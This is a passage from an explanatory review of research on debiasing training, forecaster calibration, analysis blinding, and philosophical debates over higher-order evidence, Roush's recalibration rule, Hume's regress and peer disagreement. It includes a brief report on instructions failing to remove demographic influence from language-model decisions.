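|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
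| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

These effects are large for an hour's training, and they extended beyond the problems people had practised. The game taught only three of the six forms of confirmation bias on the test, but two months later players were still less biased on the other three (d = 0.65). A second experiment with 238 people and three other biases, including anchoring, found similar reductions that lasted three months.

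Morewedge and colleagues think the game did better because it gave personal feedback and practice, though it also took twice as long. Video viewers were better at recognising and telling apart the biases just after the training, scoring 69 out of 100 against the players' 59, but were more biased themselves. This supports part of Yudkowsky's worry about teaching people the names of biases, since the group that recognised biases better was not better at avoiding them.

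However, neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. About a fifth of the participants didn't complete the follow-up.

The blind-spot result is hard to interpret for another reason. A smaller gap counts as an improvement on the test, but if the training worked, participants became less biased than most people, so their gap should have grown if they judged themselves accurately. Instead it shrank. Perhaps the feedback showed people how biased they had been all along, or perhaps they learned to give the modest answer. Either explanation would produce the same result on the test.

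### A field test with business students

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, included the untrained group that was missing before. They offered the same game to graduate students at the business school HEC Paris. In one of their courses, the students also worked on a case, based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, about a racing team that had to race or withdraw at a heavy cost. The story and payoffs favoured racing, but students who compared two graphs could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold. Nobody told the students that the game and the case were connected.

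Some students happened to play the game before they did the case, and others were due to play it afterwards. Of the 182 who had already played, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gave the reduction as 29% when first printed, but its abstract on the journal's website gives 19%, which matches the two percentages. The effect was not clearly weaker among students who had played six or seven weeks earlier (63.2% chose to race) than among those who had played up to 11 days earlier (56.8%).

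Students chose their own session dates, so careful students may have signed up earlier. The trained students did score slightly higher on a short test of reflective thinking, although the game itself may have caused that. But the effect was at least as large among the 94 students who had played within three days before or after doing the case (48.0% against 72.7%), and students that close together in the schedule probably differ less than the whole group does. Sellier and colleagues had not preregistered this analysis, though, and the groups it compares are small.

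The trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.45 versus 2.07) but not significantly more against it. They may have become more critical of the attractive option, as the training intended, or simply more cautious. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence did not explain the effect. A better test would add a version of the case in which the graphs show that the engine is safe and the story favours withdrawing. If the training taught people to look for contrary evidence, trained students should choose to race more often than untrained ones in that version.

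This is still some of the best evidence that training carries over to a new problem without a reminder. The trained students also had lower blind-spot scores than the others (0.88 against 1.27). But most of the trained students still chose the wrong option, and Scopelliti's earlier study suggests that people who think they are the most objective may gain least from training.

### Training and feedback for forecasters

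Scoring forecasts avoids the problem with blind-spot scores, because modesty alone doesn't improve a forecast's score. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested training in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. They gave some forecasters a lesson of less than an hour on skills such as checking how often similar events had happened before, averaging several estimates and reviewing past mistakes. In each of the four years, trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6–11% better than those of untrained forecasters.

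An improvement of 6–11% is modest, since it would turn a score of 0.20 into about 0.18 or 0.19. This is still the most convincing training result, because the researchers repeated it over four years, used new questions over many months, and scored the forecasts against what happened. But the forecasters knew they were competing, so the trial does not show that the same lesson would improve judgments that nobody scores.

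Feedback on calibration has a narrower effect. In *Training for calibration*, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1980) put people through 11 sessions in which they gave probabilities for 200 answers and then saw how well their probabilities had matched their accuracy. Calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. The gain carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to two others. A three-session version gave the same pattern.

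Weather forecasters get feedback on their predictions every day, and Morewedge and colleagues cite research showing that they are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge. Someone who learns that they are right only 70% of the time when they say "90%" on one subject therefore shouldn't assume that the same correction applies to another. Feedback also helps only if people change their stated probabilities in response, and Zonca's participants remained overconfident even after seeing their own accuracy.

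### Whether these methods make people underconfident

Training brought forecasters who worked in teams close to calibration without making them doubt themselves too much, which a method that teaches self-doubt could do. They remained overconfident by about 1 percentage point.

Sellier's trained students were less sure of their decision than the untrained ones, by about 4 percentage points after adjusting for which option they chose. They were still overconfident by at least 9 points on average, because the confidence scale started at 50% and only 41% of them chose correctly. The untrained students were overconfident by at least 22 points. But the case was designed to mislead people, and the same drop in confidence might be a mistake on an ordinary problem.

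There is less evidence about the instructions. Researchers have mostly tested them on people or questions where some correction was needed, which makes overcorrection hard to see. A disagreeing perspective did harm on easier questions, which suggests that overcorrection can happen. Cutting every stated probability by 10 points improves the Brier score by 0.01 for someone who was 10 points overconfident, and worsens it by 0.01 for someone who was already calibrated. General advice to be less sure is therefore as likely to hurt as to help unless people know which of the two they are.

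### Hiding the information that causes the bias

All these methods require people to notice or resist a bias. Another approach is to withhold the biasing information until they have made their judgment. The researchers who estimated insect damage to plants could not make themselves fair by trying, but working blind made that effort unnecessary.

Scientists face the same problem when they analyse data. They must decide which participants to exclude, how to handle extreme values and when to stop looking for mistakes in their code, and if they know the result, they may check harder when it is unwelcome. *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration* (Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen, 2025) describes blinding as a way to prevent this.

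1. A data manager alters the data to remove the effect under study. In an experiment on whether a reminder increases donations, for example, the manager could shuffle the donation amounts among the participants.
2. The analyst receives the altered data and writes the full analysis. They can still see how the donations are distributed and who failed the comprehension questions, but not whether the reminder worked.
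3. The analyst registers the finished analysis, then receives the real data and runs it.

Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen recommend the method after taking part in a large project that repeated published social science experiments. The original researchers could comment on the plans beforehand, but raised many of their objections after seeing the results. Some concerned real coding errors, and both teams had made errors. By then both sides knew whether the original finding had held up, so neither could judge an objection without knowing whom it would help. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen propose showing the original researchers the blinded data and the analysis, so that they can object before they know the result.

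Nobody has yet tested whether this proposal reduces such disputes. In an earlier study by Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers (2023), researchers who used analysis blinding departed from their plans less often than researchers who preregistered them. That shows the method is practical, but it is only indirect evidence of less bias, since a plan written with the data at hand should need fewer changes anyway. Blinding also can't settle disagreements of principle, such as whether a new group of online participants is comparable with the old one. It protects only the choices researchers make before they see the result, so they can still argue about what the result means.

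The case for blinding rests more on how it works than on trials. If analysts don't know which choices favour the result they prefer, their preference can't influence those choices. Having someone else remove the names from arguments can work similarly, since many of Trouche's participants rejected their own bad arguments when they thought a stranger had made them.

Telling people to ignore information they already have is much less reliable, but it is hard to measure how badly they fail, because nobody can make the same decision both knowing a job applicant's race and never having known it. Researchers can make that comparison with a language model. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two older models 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's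 race and gender. Including these details changed GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.9 on a logarithmic scale of the odds of "yes". Telling the model to ignore the details increased the gap from the answers it gave without them to 4.6, and asking what it would have decided had it not known them increased the gap to 9.2. These instructions did reduce some of the average differences between groups, so the answers could look fairer overall while individual decisions moved further from the blind ones.

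## Philosophical arguments on correcting for one's own unreliability

Trials can show which methods reduce people's errors, but they can't show how confident a person should be after learning that they may have reasoned badly. Philosophers have argued about this question mostly through invented cases, where the facts are clear and only the right response is disputed.

### Learning that one's reasoning may be impaired

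Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, imagines a volunteer in an experiment on a drug that ruins people's ability to solve simple logic puzzles. The drug affects 80% of people, who then almost always give wrong answers. They feel normal, and videos show them defending absurd answers with complete confidence. Before handing out any pills, the experimenters set a practice puzzle: if all bulls are fierce, and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, what must be true? The volunteer correctly works out that Ferdinand is not a bull, and is extremely confident in this answer. The experimenters then reveal that they had already put the drug in the volunteer's coffee.

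The volunteer has received higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable one's reasoning is rather than about the question itself, and has learned nothing new about bulls. Such evidence also comes up in ordinary life, as when a nurse tells a doctor that the doctor has been awake for 36 hours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of a pilot working out whether she has enough fuel at an altitude where thin air may impair her thinking.

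Christensen argues that the volunteer should become much less confident, even if they are one of the 20% whom the drug doesn't affect. They would be unreasonable to bet heavily on their answer. If the question had been about the right dose for a critically ill patient, it would be wrong to write the prescription without having someone else check it.

The volunteer could reply, "My answer is plainly right, and the drug makes people give wrong answers, so I must be immune." That conclusion is true here, but the people in the videos said the same thing about their wrong answers. Christensen concludes that the volunteer must "bracket" the original reasoning, setting it aside at least in part when judging whether it can be trusted. If the volunteer sets it aside completely, they have just the 80% chance that the drug has worked to go on, so the answer has only about a 20% chance of being right.

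This has a drawback, because the premises of the puzzle still prove the answer. Christensen compares two jurors who have seen overwhelming evidence against a suspect. One learns that the suspect has an identical twin, which weakens the evidence. The other learns that somebody has slipped them a drug that distorts their judgement of explanations. The evidence is as strong as before, but this juror can no longer trust their reading of it, and so has to be less confident of the suspect's guilt than the evidence supports.

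Higher-order evidence also affects people differently depending on whom it is about. A friend who knows everything the volunteer knows, but drank no coffee, can stay confident that Ferdinand is not a bull. So two people with the same information should sometimes doubt the same answer to different degrees. The same standard still applies to both, because the friend would also have to become less confident after drinking the drugged coffee.

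If all the volunteers who drank the coffee stayed certain of their answers, the immune fifth would have a Brier score of 0 and the others a score of 1, for an average of 0.8 (lower is better). If everyone dropped to 20% confidence, the immune would score 0.64 and the others 0.04, for an average of 0.16. Lowering confidence makes the group's average much better, but it worsens the scores of the people who reasoned well.

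Christensen reports that some fellow philosophers think the volunteer's confidence should fall to 20%, some think it shouldn't fall at all, and others choose something in between.

### The reply that one should believe what the evidence supports

In *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat* (2014), Maria Lasonen-Aarnio considers a climber who has repeatedly checked an anchor and then learns that the altitude may be affecting their reasoning. She starts from the common view that a belief is rational if it comes from following a correct rule, such as inferring q from "p" and "if p, then q". Such a rule is still correct when people have reason to think they have misapplied it. If the climber followed the rules properly, trusting the anchor is still rational by those rules. If the warning also obliges the climber to doubt the anchor, then correct rules require both trusting and doubting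 it.

Lasonen-Aarnio examines three ways out and finds problems with each.

- **One master rule with an exception for every kind of warning.** A person could receive evidence that the master rule itself is wrong. Allowing for that would take further exceptions, probably without end, and nobody could state such a rule or use it as a guide.
- **Accepting that the climber does wrong either way.** This leaves it unexplained why doubting the anchor would be the better choice.
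- **Ranking the rules, with warnings at the top.** A person could have evidence that the ranking is wrong, which calls for a rule about rankings, then a rule about that rule, and so on.

She concludes that a belief can stay rational even when a person has what looks like strong evidence that it isn't. But she agrees that people who ignore such evidence deserve criticism, because ignoring it is a bad habit for anyone who wants true beliefs. Skipper's *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas* defends the view she rejects and argues that it need not lead to dilemmas. Christensen accepts some conflict, but points out that when keeping a promise conflicts with relieving suffering, there may still be a best thing to do, even though it sacrifices something of value.

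Michael Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015), reaches a stronger conclusion from a premise that most philosophers accept. The premise is that it is irrational to hold a belief while also believing that one's situation makes it irrational. His argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a person's situation requires some belief, but that misleading evidence makes it rational to think the belief irrational.
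2. If the person thinks this and drops the belief, they lack a belief that their situation requires.
3. If they think this and keep the belief, they hold a belief that they consider irrational, which the premise rules out.
4. So misleading evidence can never make it rational to think that a required belief is irrational.

Titelbaum extends this to all false beliefs about what rationality requires, if people could work out the truth by reasoning alone. On this view, the volunteer who solved the puzzle should keep believing the answer. The premises about Ferdinand support it, and nothing the volunteer is told about the coffee could make it rational to think that they don't.

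The argument shows only that the required belief and the rational doubt cannot occur together. Christensen's supporters can answer that the belief stopped being required when the volunteer heard about the drug. Titelbaum replies that a rule letting outside evidence override the requirements of reasoning would, in some possible case, permit rejecting the rule itself. *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) makes a different objection, applying to beliefs about rationality the platitude that a belief on any subject can be both rational and mistaken.

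| | If the volunteer reasoned well | If the drug spoiled the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Christensen | Confidence should fall, at some cost | Confidence should fall |
| Lasonen-Aarnio | The belief may stay rational, but a person who ignores the warning deserves criticism | The belief was never rational |
| Titelbaum | The volunteer should keep the belief | The belief was a mistake from the start, and keeping it is another |

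The volunteer can't tell which column applies, because the drug leaves people feeling normal. Titelbaum discusses the same worry about his view of disagreement, which says that a person who has reasoned well should stand firm. A person who has reasoned badly will think this advice applies to them too. He answers that a rule for people who have judged the evidence correctly doesn't have to help them find out whether they have. That is a fair defence of a standard for assessing beliefs, which is how he describes his project. Used as advice, the rule would encourage sceptical asymmetry, since nearly everyone would place themselves in the left-hand column. Someone deciding what to do needs a policy they can follow without knowing which column they are in, and Christensen and Lasonen-Aarnio are closer on this than they seem.

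### Roush's recalibration rule

Christensen doesn't say how far confidence should fall, but the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush gives a rule for this in *Second Guessing* (2009). Her example is a witness who is 95% sure that John committed a murder, then learns that psychologists have found that confident eyewitnesses are right less often than they think.

Let q be the claim that John is the murderer, P the witness's credence, and PR an objective probability, such as the rate at which claims of this kind prove true. In the notation of Roush (2017), in *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, the principle is

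P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

The bar means "given that". If a person has credence x in q, and the claims they hold with credence x turn out to be true at rate y, they should change their credence in q to y. For example, if witnesses who are 95% sure are right 70% of the time, a witness who is 95% sure and has no reason to think this case is different should lower their credence to 70%.

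Roush derives the rule from the Principal Principle, the widely accepted principle that one's credence in a claim should match what one takes its objective probability to be. The witness knows that their credence is x and believes that, when it is x, the objective probability that they are right is y. It follows that the objective probability of John's guilt is y, so their credence should be y.

The rule conflicts with a principle that many philosophers have found obvious, that one's credence in q, given that one's credence in q is x, should be x. Roush thinks this is true only for someone who has no other relevant information about probabilities. Someone who is sure of something has a reason to be less sure if they know that people who are this sure are often wrong, but being sure is not a reason by itself.

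The correction can raise or lower confidence. People who find that their "70%" claims come true 85% of the time should become more confident, and those who are already calibrated should change nothing. The size of the correction depends on how unreliable a person is, not on the mere possibility of error. Some creationists argue that their theory deserves equal standing in schools because science is fallible, and Roush replies that admitting a small chance of error justifies only a small correction.

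The y in the rule is a person's own estimate of their reliability, taking everything relevant into account, so Roush expects the rule to improve people's beliefs only if those estimates are sound. The blind-spot surveys suggest that estimates based on introspection will often be too high.

### Whether a perfectly coherent person could use the rule

Bayesians usually define an ideal reasoner as someone whose credences obey the laws of probability and who updates them by Bayes' rule. Many also assume that such a person knows their own credences perfectly, which creates a problem for Roush's rule. If they are certain that their credence in a claim is x, and that claims they hold with credence x are true at rate y, the rule requires their credence to be y. They would then have both credences at once, which is possible only if x and y are equal.

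Roush accepts that her rule seems coherent only for people whose knowledge of their own credences is imperfect. She argues that this is no defect, because how strongly a person believes something is an ordinary fact about the world, like the number of people infected with swine flu, and rationality doesn't require perfect knowledge of such facts. The difficulty is also smaller if the rule describes a change over time, in which someone starts with a credence of x, learns about their record, and moves to a credence of y.

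In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns the outcomes along the way must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Such a forecaster gives zero probability to finding that, over an endless run of forecasts, only 70% of their "90%" claims come true. If that happens anyway, they can't use Bayes' rule to update on it, because the rule doesn't cover events that were given zero probability. Dawid described the consequences for the theory of coherence as "destructive".

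A forecaster can be certain of being calibrated and still not be. Oakes (1985) showed that no prior is "self-calibrating" in Dawid's sense, meaning roughly that no set of starting beliefs guarantees calibration whatever happens. For example, it might rain whenever the forecaster puts the chance of rain below 50% and stay dry otherwise. Forecasts below 50% would then always be too low and all the others too high, however carefully the forecaster learned from the past.

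Dawid's theorem depends on feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews what happens without it. Coherent people who get no feedback expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose someone must state the chance of heads for each of a thousand tosses of a bent coin without seeing any results, and thinks it equally likely that the coin lands heads 60% or 80% of the time. The coherent answer is 70% for every toss, even though this person is almost sure that the actual share of heads will be about ten points higher or lower. If they then learn that 800 tosses came up heads, Bayes' rule alone moves them to about 80% for the next toss.

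In that case recalibrating is Bayesian updating, and the same holds whenever people make many judgements before learning any of the answers, as in a quiz. Dawid's forecaster has already learned from each outcome and so expects to find nothing left to correct, but real people, including Tetlock's experts, leave many errors uncorrected. The theorem shows that an ideal reasoner would never expect to need Roush's rule, but a person who was equally certain of their own calibration would have to treat a bad record as impossible.

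Another response is to redefine calibration. *The calibration question* (1984) proposes treating calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion, which makes every coherent person well calibrated. This removes the conflict, but it also means calibration can't be used to compare two coherent people, even when one's forecasts come true far more often than the other's.

Higher-order evidence also creates a puzzle about updating. Christensen imagines a scientist who thinks on Sunday that a certain result would strongly support a theory, whether or not somebody drugs the scientist's coffee on Monday. On Monday the scientist gets the result but also learns that the coffee was drugged, and so shouldn't be confident in the theory. The right credence on Monday is therefore lower than the scientist's Sunday credence in the theory conditional on the same facts. Christensen at first took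 this as a counterexample to Bayesian updating, but he grants that the scientist also learns that it is now Monday, and Bayesians have no agreed way to handle beliefs about what time it is.

Logical puzzles raise a sharper conflict, because the laws of probability require certainty in every logical truth. Climenhaga (2017) discusses an example in *Comments on Leonard, "A Puzzle about Probabilism"*. Anna considers a convoluted sentence that is a logical truth, after learning that she currently solves only 20% of such problems. Coherence seems to require a credence of 1, but her record seems to require a much lower one. Climenhaga suggests that Anna doubts whether the sentence in front of her expresses a truth. It isn't a truth of logic that the sentence expresses one, so she can be unsure of this without breaking the laws of probability. The volunteer who doubts the answer about Ferdinand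 could be described in the same way.

### Calibrationism and its critics

Calibrationism is the general view behind Roush's rule. Its supporters hold that people should match their credences to how reliable they expect to be, or treat themselves like measuring instruments, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* puts it. In *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, Schoenfield (2015) argues that the view has two versions, neither of which is satisfactory.

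A doctor whose diagnoses are right 90% of the time might misread a scan that clearly shows a fracture and conclude that the bone is intact. One version of calibrationism applies the doctor's reliability to the judgement they actually made, so they should be 90% confident that the bone is intact. That confidence seems irrational when the scan shows the opposite. If rational confidence depends only on what people conclude and how often they are right, the evidence in front of them has no role.

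The other version applies the doctor's reliability to whatever the evidence supports, so they should be 90% confident that the bone is broken. This takes the scan into account, but the doctor can follow the advice only by reading the scan correctly. Calibrationism was attractive because it seemed to help people who can't be sure they have read their evidence correctly.

The dilemma is a serious problem for calibrationism as a complete theory of rational belief, but less of a problem for a more modest use of the rule, as a second step after a person has judged the evidence as well as they can. The doctor's 90% is then the best figure available to someone who doesn't know that they have misread the scan, though the misreading is still a mistake. A good record can't replace looking at the evidence, as we saw with the forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning.

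Isaacs (2021) argues in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism* that calibrationism relies on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is. Suppose a radiologist identifies 90% of tumours and clears 90% of healthy patients, and 1% of patients have a tumour. Out of 1,000 patients, the radiologist will flag 9 of the 10 who have a tumour and 99 of the 990 who don't. Only 9 of the 108 flagged patients, about 8%, have a tumour, so being right 90% of the time doesn't justify being 90% sure that a flagged patient has one.

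Roush's version of the rule can avoid this mistake because it uses the rate at which claims like this one prove true, which is 8% for the radiologist's flagged patients. But that rate holds only for similar patients. In a clinic where half the patients have tumours, the same radiologist would be right about 90% of those flagged. A person's rate on one kind of question can therefore be badly wrong for another, even if their skill is the same on both.

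### Hume's regress

If people should doubt their judgements because they are fallible, perhaps they should also doubt their estimates of how fallible they are. David Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that this reasoning would destroy all belief.

1. A person judges a question and reaches some degree of confidence.
2. They remember that their judgement has often failed, so they correct their confidence in the light of "a kind of history" of its successes and errors.
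3. Their estimate of that history is also a fallible judgement, so they must add a new doubt. Hume insists that this weakens the belief even if the new judgement is favourable, because it is itself only probable.
4. The judgement in step 3 is fallible too, and so on without end. Each doubt removes something, until none of the original confidence is left.

Hume didn't think anyone could end up in this state. He wrote that nature makes us judge just as it makes us breathe. After a second round of doubt the mind's action becomes "forc'd and unnatural", and further doubts have less and less effect. He took this to show that belief is more a matter of feeling than of reasoning, since reasoning alone would have destroyed it. Later critics judged Hume's argument harshly. According to *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, the philosopher David Stove called it "one of the worst arguments" ever to take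 in a man of genius.

The main error is in step 3, since a new doubt need not lower confidence. Suppose someone estimates that claims like theirs come true 70% of the time, and so is 70% confident in one of them. They then realise that the estimate could be ten points off. If it is as likely to be too low as too high, the rate is equally likely to be 60% or 80%, and the average is still 70%. Wondering whether the error is ten points or only five doesn't change that. Their confidence should change only if they have reason to think the estimate is too high or too low on balance, and the change may be upward, as in Hume's own example of a mathematician who becomes more confident each time he goes over a proof, and more confident still when his friends approve it.

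Confidence also can't disappear, because someone who becomes less confident that it will rain must become more confident that it won't, and that judgement is fallible too. Even if every doubt did lower confidence, the total reduction could be small. A person who starts at 90% and loses 10 points, then 1, then 0.1, and so on, will never fall below about 78.9%.

The argument may be tempting because the chance that every judgement in the series is right does shrink towards zero as the series gets longer. If each judgement has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that the first 44 are all right is about 1%. But whether it rains doesn't depend on all of them being right.

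Peter Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* (2018), makes a more basic objection, that reason doesn't oblige anyone to begin the series of corrections. He thinks philosophers missed this because they rarely worked through specific examples, and he finds signs in the later *Enquiry* that Hume changed his mind.

A measured record is such an example. If 70 of a forecaster's last 100 claims at 90% came true, that figure already reflects every source of error in those claims, including any mistakes the forecaster made about their own reliability, so the forecaster needs no further correction for them. The forecaster can still ask whether 100 claims are enough, or whether the next claim resembles the old ones, but these are ordinary questions about evidence that more claims will help answer. The forecaster lowers their confidence in such claims to 70% and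 keeps recording the results. If the claims now held at 70% come true 70% of the time, Roush's rule requires no further change. She offers this kind of stopping point as a remedy for chronic second-guessers, who, in the research she cites, tend to be anxious and indecisive but no less intelligent than other people.

Using a record requires the ability to read it and count correctly. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen considered a drug that makes people wildly wrong about everything, including how to correct for the drug. He said "It beats me" about what it would be rational to believe after getting excellent evidence of having taken it.

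## Philosophical arguments on how far to yield to those who disagree

Disagreement with a sensible person is a common kind of higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is. If two people consider the same facts and reach contradictory answers, at least one of them is wrong. Philosophers mostly discuss disagreement with an "epistemic peer", someone as well informed as oneself and as likely to be right on the question.

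### Two diners and one bill

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines five friends who finish a meal and agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. One works out in their head that everyone owes $43, and another gets $45. The two have done this together many times. They usually agree, and when they differ, each has been right equally often. Neither has drunk more wine than the other or feels more or less sure than usual. Christensen concludes that the first diner should now think $45 about as likely as $43.

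A calculation supports him. Suppose each diner gets the sum right 99% of the time and their errors are independent. Each should be 99% sure of their own answer before comparing, but just under 50% sure after learning that the answers differ, because the two are equally likely to have made a mistake. To stay 90% sure, a diner would need a friend who makes mistakes about nine times as often as they do.

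Christensen reaches the same conclusion about disagreements that don't involve a simple sum. If two weather forecasters with equal Brier scores study the same data, and one puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%, each should move towards the other's estimate.

Some philosophers reply that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one opinion, so both people may keep their own. Christensen answers with the example of two doctors who examine the same patient. One gives a theory of the illness 65% and its rival 35%, and the other gives the reverse, because one cares more about simplicity and the other about fit with the data. The first doctor's theory calls for an excruciating treatment, and the rival theory calls for a different one. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to prescribe the excruciating treatment while admitting that the colleague's opinion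 has equal support. If the colleague's way of weighing evidence is usually just as accurate, the first doctor has no reason to expect to be right this time.

The argument has less force when the gap is small. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), Thomas Kelly imagines one person with a credence of 70% and another slightly below that, each of whom considers both figures reasonable. He sees no reason for either to change their credence. The choice makes little difference to accuracy, since being two points away from the right probability adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score.

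### Reasons that don't depend on the disputed answer

The first diner might say, "The answer is $43, so my friend has made a mistake this time, however good their record." Christensen discusses a version of this argument from the philosopher Richard Foley, who thinks that disagreeing with someone you know nothing special about can itself cancel your reason to trust them.

Christensen agrees that the conflict is evidence of the friend's mistake, but argues that it is equally evidence of one's own. If two people wear the same reliable make of watch, and one reads 4:10 and the other 4:20, neither should trust their own watch more just because they are wearing it. Being able to see only one's own reasoning is not a reason to favor it either. Before doing the sum, the diners would have agreed that, if they got different answers, each was equally likely to be wrong, and they already knew that each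 would then have a convincing calculation in mind.

He therefore proposes an independence requirement. People should judge who is more likely to be mistaken without relying on their own reasoning about the disputed question. If a mistake of their own would explain the disagreement as well as a mistake by the other person, they should move towards the other person's view. They can still discount a parent who insists that their child is the best violinist in the school, because parents tend to overrate their own children, and that reason does not depend on how well this child plays.

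Suppose the second diner had said $450, which is more than the whole bill. Surely the first diner may ignore that answer. Christensen explains this by the methods the two diners used, rather than simply by the answer being obviously wrong. The first diner has checked $450 against the total, which is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and has good reason to think that the second diner has not. The first diner can rely on this difference in methods without assuming that $43 is right.

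High confidence alone would not be enough, as his lottery example shows. Each of a million tickets has three numbers printed on it, and their sum is the number entered in the draw. Someone adds up the numbers on a friend's ticket and is almost certain that it hasn't won. The friend then adds them up and gets the winning number. Suppose each of them makes a mistake 1% of the time, and a mistake could produce any of the million numbers.

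- The ticket may have won and the first person added wrongly. The chance of this is one in a million times 1%, or one in 100 million.
- The ticket may have lost and the friend's mistake happened to give the winning number. The chance of this is 1% times one in a million, which is also one in 100 million.

So the first person should go from near certainty to about even odds, provided the friend isn't joking.

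### Elga's argument from a series of races

Adam Elga gave the best-known argument for yielding to peers in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Two friends judge horse races by eye, and each begins by thinking the other equally good at it. Suppose one of them can reasonably be 70% sure of being right whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, that friend should expect to have been right in about 70 and, if the cases are independent, should be more than 99.99% sure of having the better record. The friend should therefore conclude, without having learned any results, that he or she is the better judge.

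Elga finds this absurd, because the person has learned only that the two of them disagreed. The friend could use the same hundred races to reach the opposite conclusion. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning "bootstrapping", and Elga thinks its absurdity rules out giving one's own judgment any extra weight. The objection also applies to the people in the advice experiments, who moved only about a third of the way towards advisers they had rated as equally accurate.

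His "equal weight view" covers more than disputes between equals. After a disagreement, a person should be as confident of being right as they would have been beforehand if they had known only the circumstances of the dispute, setting aside their reasoning about it. If they know that their friend can't think straight in hot weather and is wrong in 80% of their hot-weather disputes, they should be 80% sure of being right on a hot day. Under the same rule, people should defer to better judges and give less weight to worse ones. The rule also covers the absurd bill, since most people would expect to be right when a friend's answer strikes them as insane. But if the friend finds their answer equally insane, and past disputes of that kind have gone each way about half the time, they should be 50% sure.

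One objection to equal weight is that it would make people give up nearly all their opinions on politics, morality and philosophy, since thoughtful people disagree about all of them. Elga replies that people rarely count their opponents as peers on these subjects. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and Ann thinks Beth is also wrong about most of the other questions they have discussed, such as whether people have souls and whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to get abortion wrong and need not give Beth's opinion equal weight.

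Elga's reply lets people keep their convictions and describes how they in fact rank their opponents, but it doesn't show that the ranking is fair. Beth can discount Ann's opinion in exactly the same way, and both are relying only on earlier disagreements that nobody has settled. This looks very much like the case of the race judge who counts disputes and becomes convinced of their own superiority. If Ann set aside all the connected questions at once, she might have no reason left to think herself the better judge.

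### Kelly's total evidence view

Kelly objects that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence itself. Suppose two people share evidence that supports a claim to degree 20%. One has judged it correctly and has a credence of 20%, and the other has misjudged it and has a credence of 80%. The table compares the credences that several views recommend for them after they talk. In the "extra weight" row, each person gives their own opinion three-quarters of the weight.

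| View | Person who started at 20% | Person who started at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 50% | 50% |
| Extra weight for one's own opinion | 35% | 65% |
| Right reasons: the correct judgment stands | 20% | 20% |
| Total evidence (Kelly) | Between 20% and 50% | Between 20% and 50% |

Under the equal weight view, two people whose confidence in a claim averages 50% would both end at 50%, whatever the evidence supported. Kelly finds it odd that the evidence should stop mattering as soon as two people have reacted to it. Worse, if the evidence supported only 30% confidence, and the two had misjudged it and arrived at 70% and 90%, they would become reasonable in holding 80% just by meeting and averaging.

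Kelly thinks that even the person who judged correctly should give some weight to the other's opinion. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to one colleague after another, each of whom independently calls it unsound. The mathematician should become less sure, even though the proof is valid. Kelly treats people's opinions as one part of the total evidence and the original evidence as the rest. Opinion can outweigh the original evidence when a great many peers have judged independently, but it counts for almost nothing when a peer claims that one person's share of a bill is more than the whole bill.

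Kelly also rejects Elga's bootstrapping argument. It works against the view that people may be 70% sure of being right in every dispute, but Kelly would allow that confidence only to someone whose view the evidence really supports. A student who at first takes another member of a seminar for a peer, then hears them give weak arguments week after week, can reasonably conclude that they are a poorer judge, even though all the evidence comes from questions on which the two disagree. The student has heard the other's arguments, whereas Elga's race judges could compare only their verdicts.

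However, a dogmatic student would have the same impression of good arguments. Kelly admits that the two cases may feel alike, but says it still matters which one a person is in. As advice, this has the same weakness as Titelbaum's rule that people who have reasoned well should stand firm. Suppose people who start at 80% and 20% turn out to be right equally often. Their average Brier score is 0.34 if they all stand firm, and improves to 0.25 if they all move to 50%.

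They could do better still if a second look at the evidence helped them find out who was right. If the side they jointly preferred after a second look was right 70% of the time, they could give it a probability of 70% and score 0.21. So a practical version of the dispute depends on how often second looks succeed, and two people could measure this by tracking disagreements that were later settled. Elga could accept the result, because the outcome of a second look is one of the circumstances of a dispute.

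### People as thermometers

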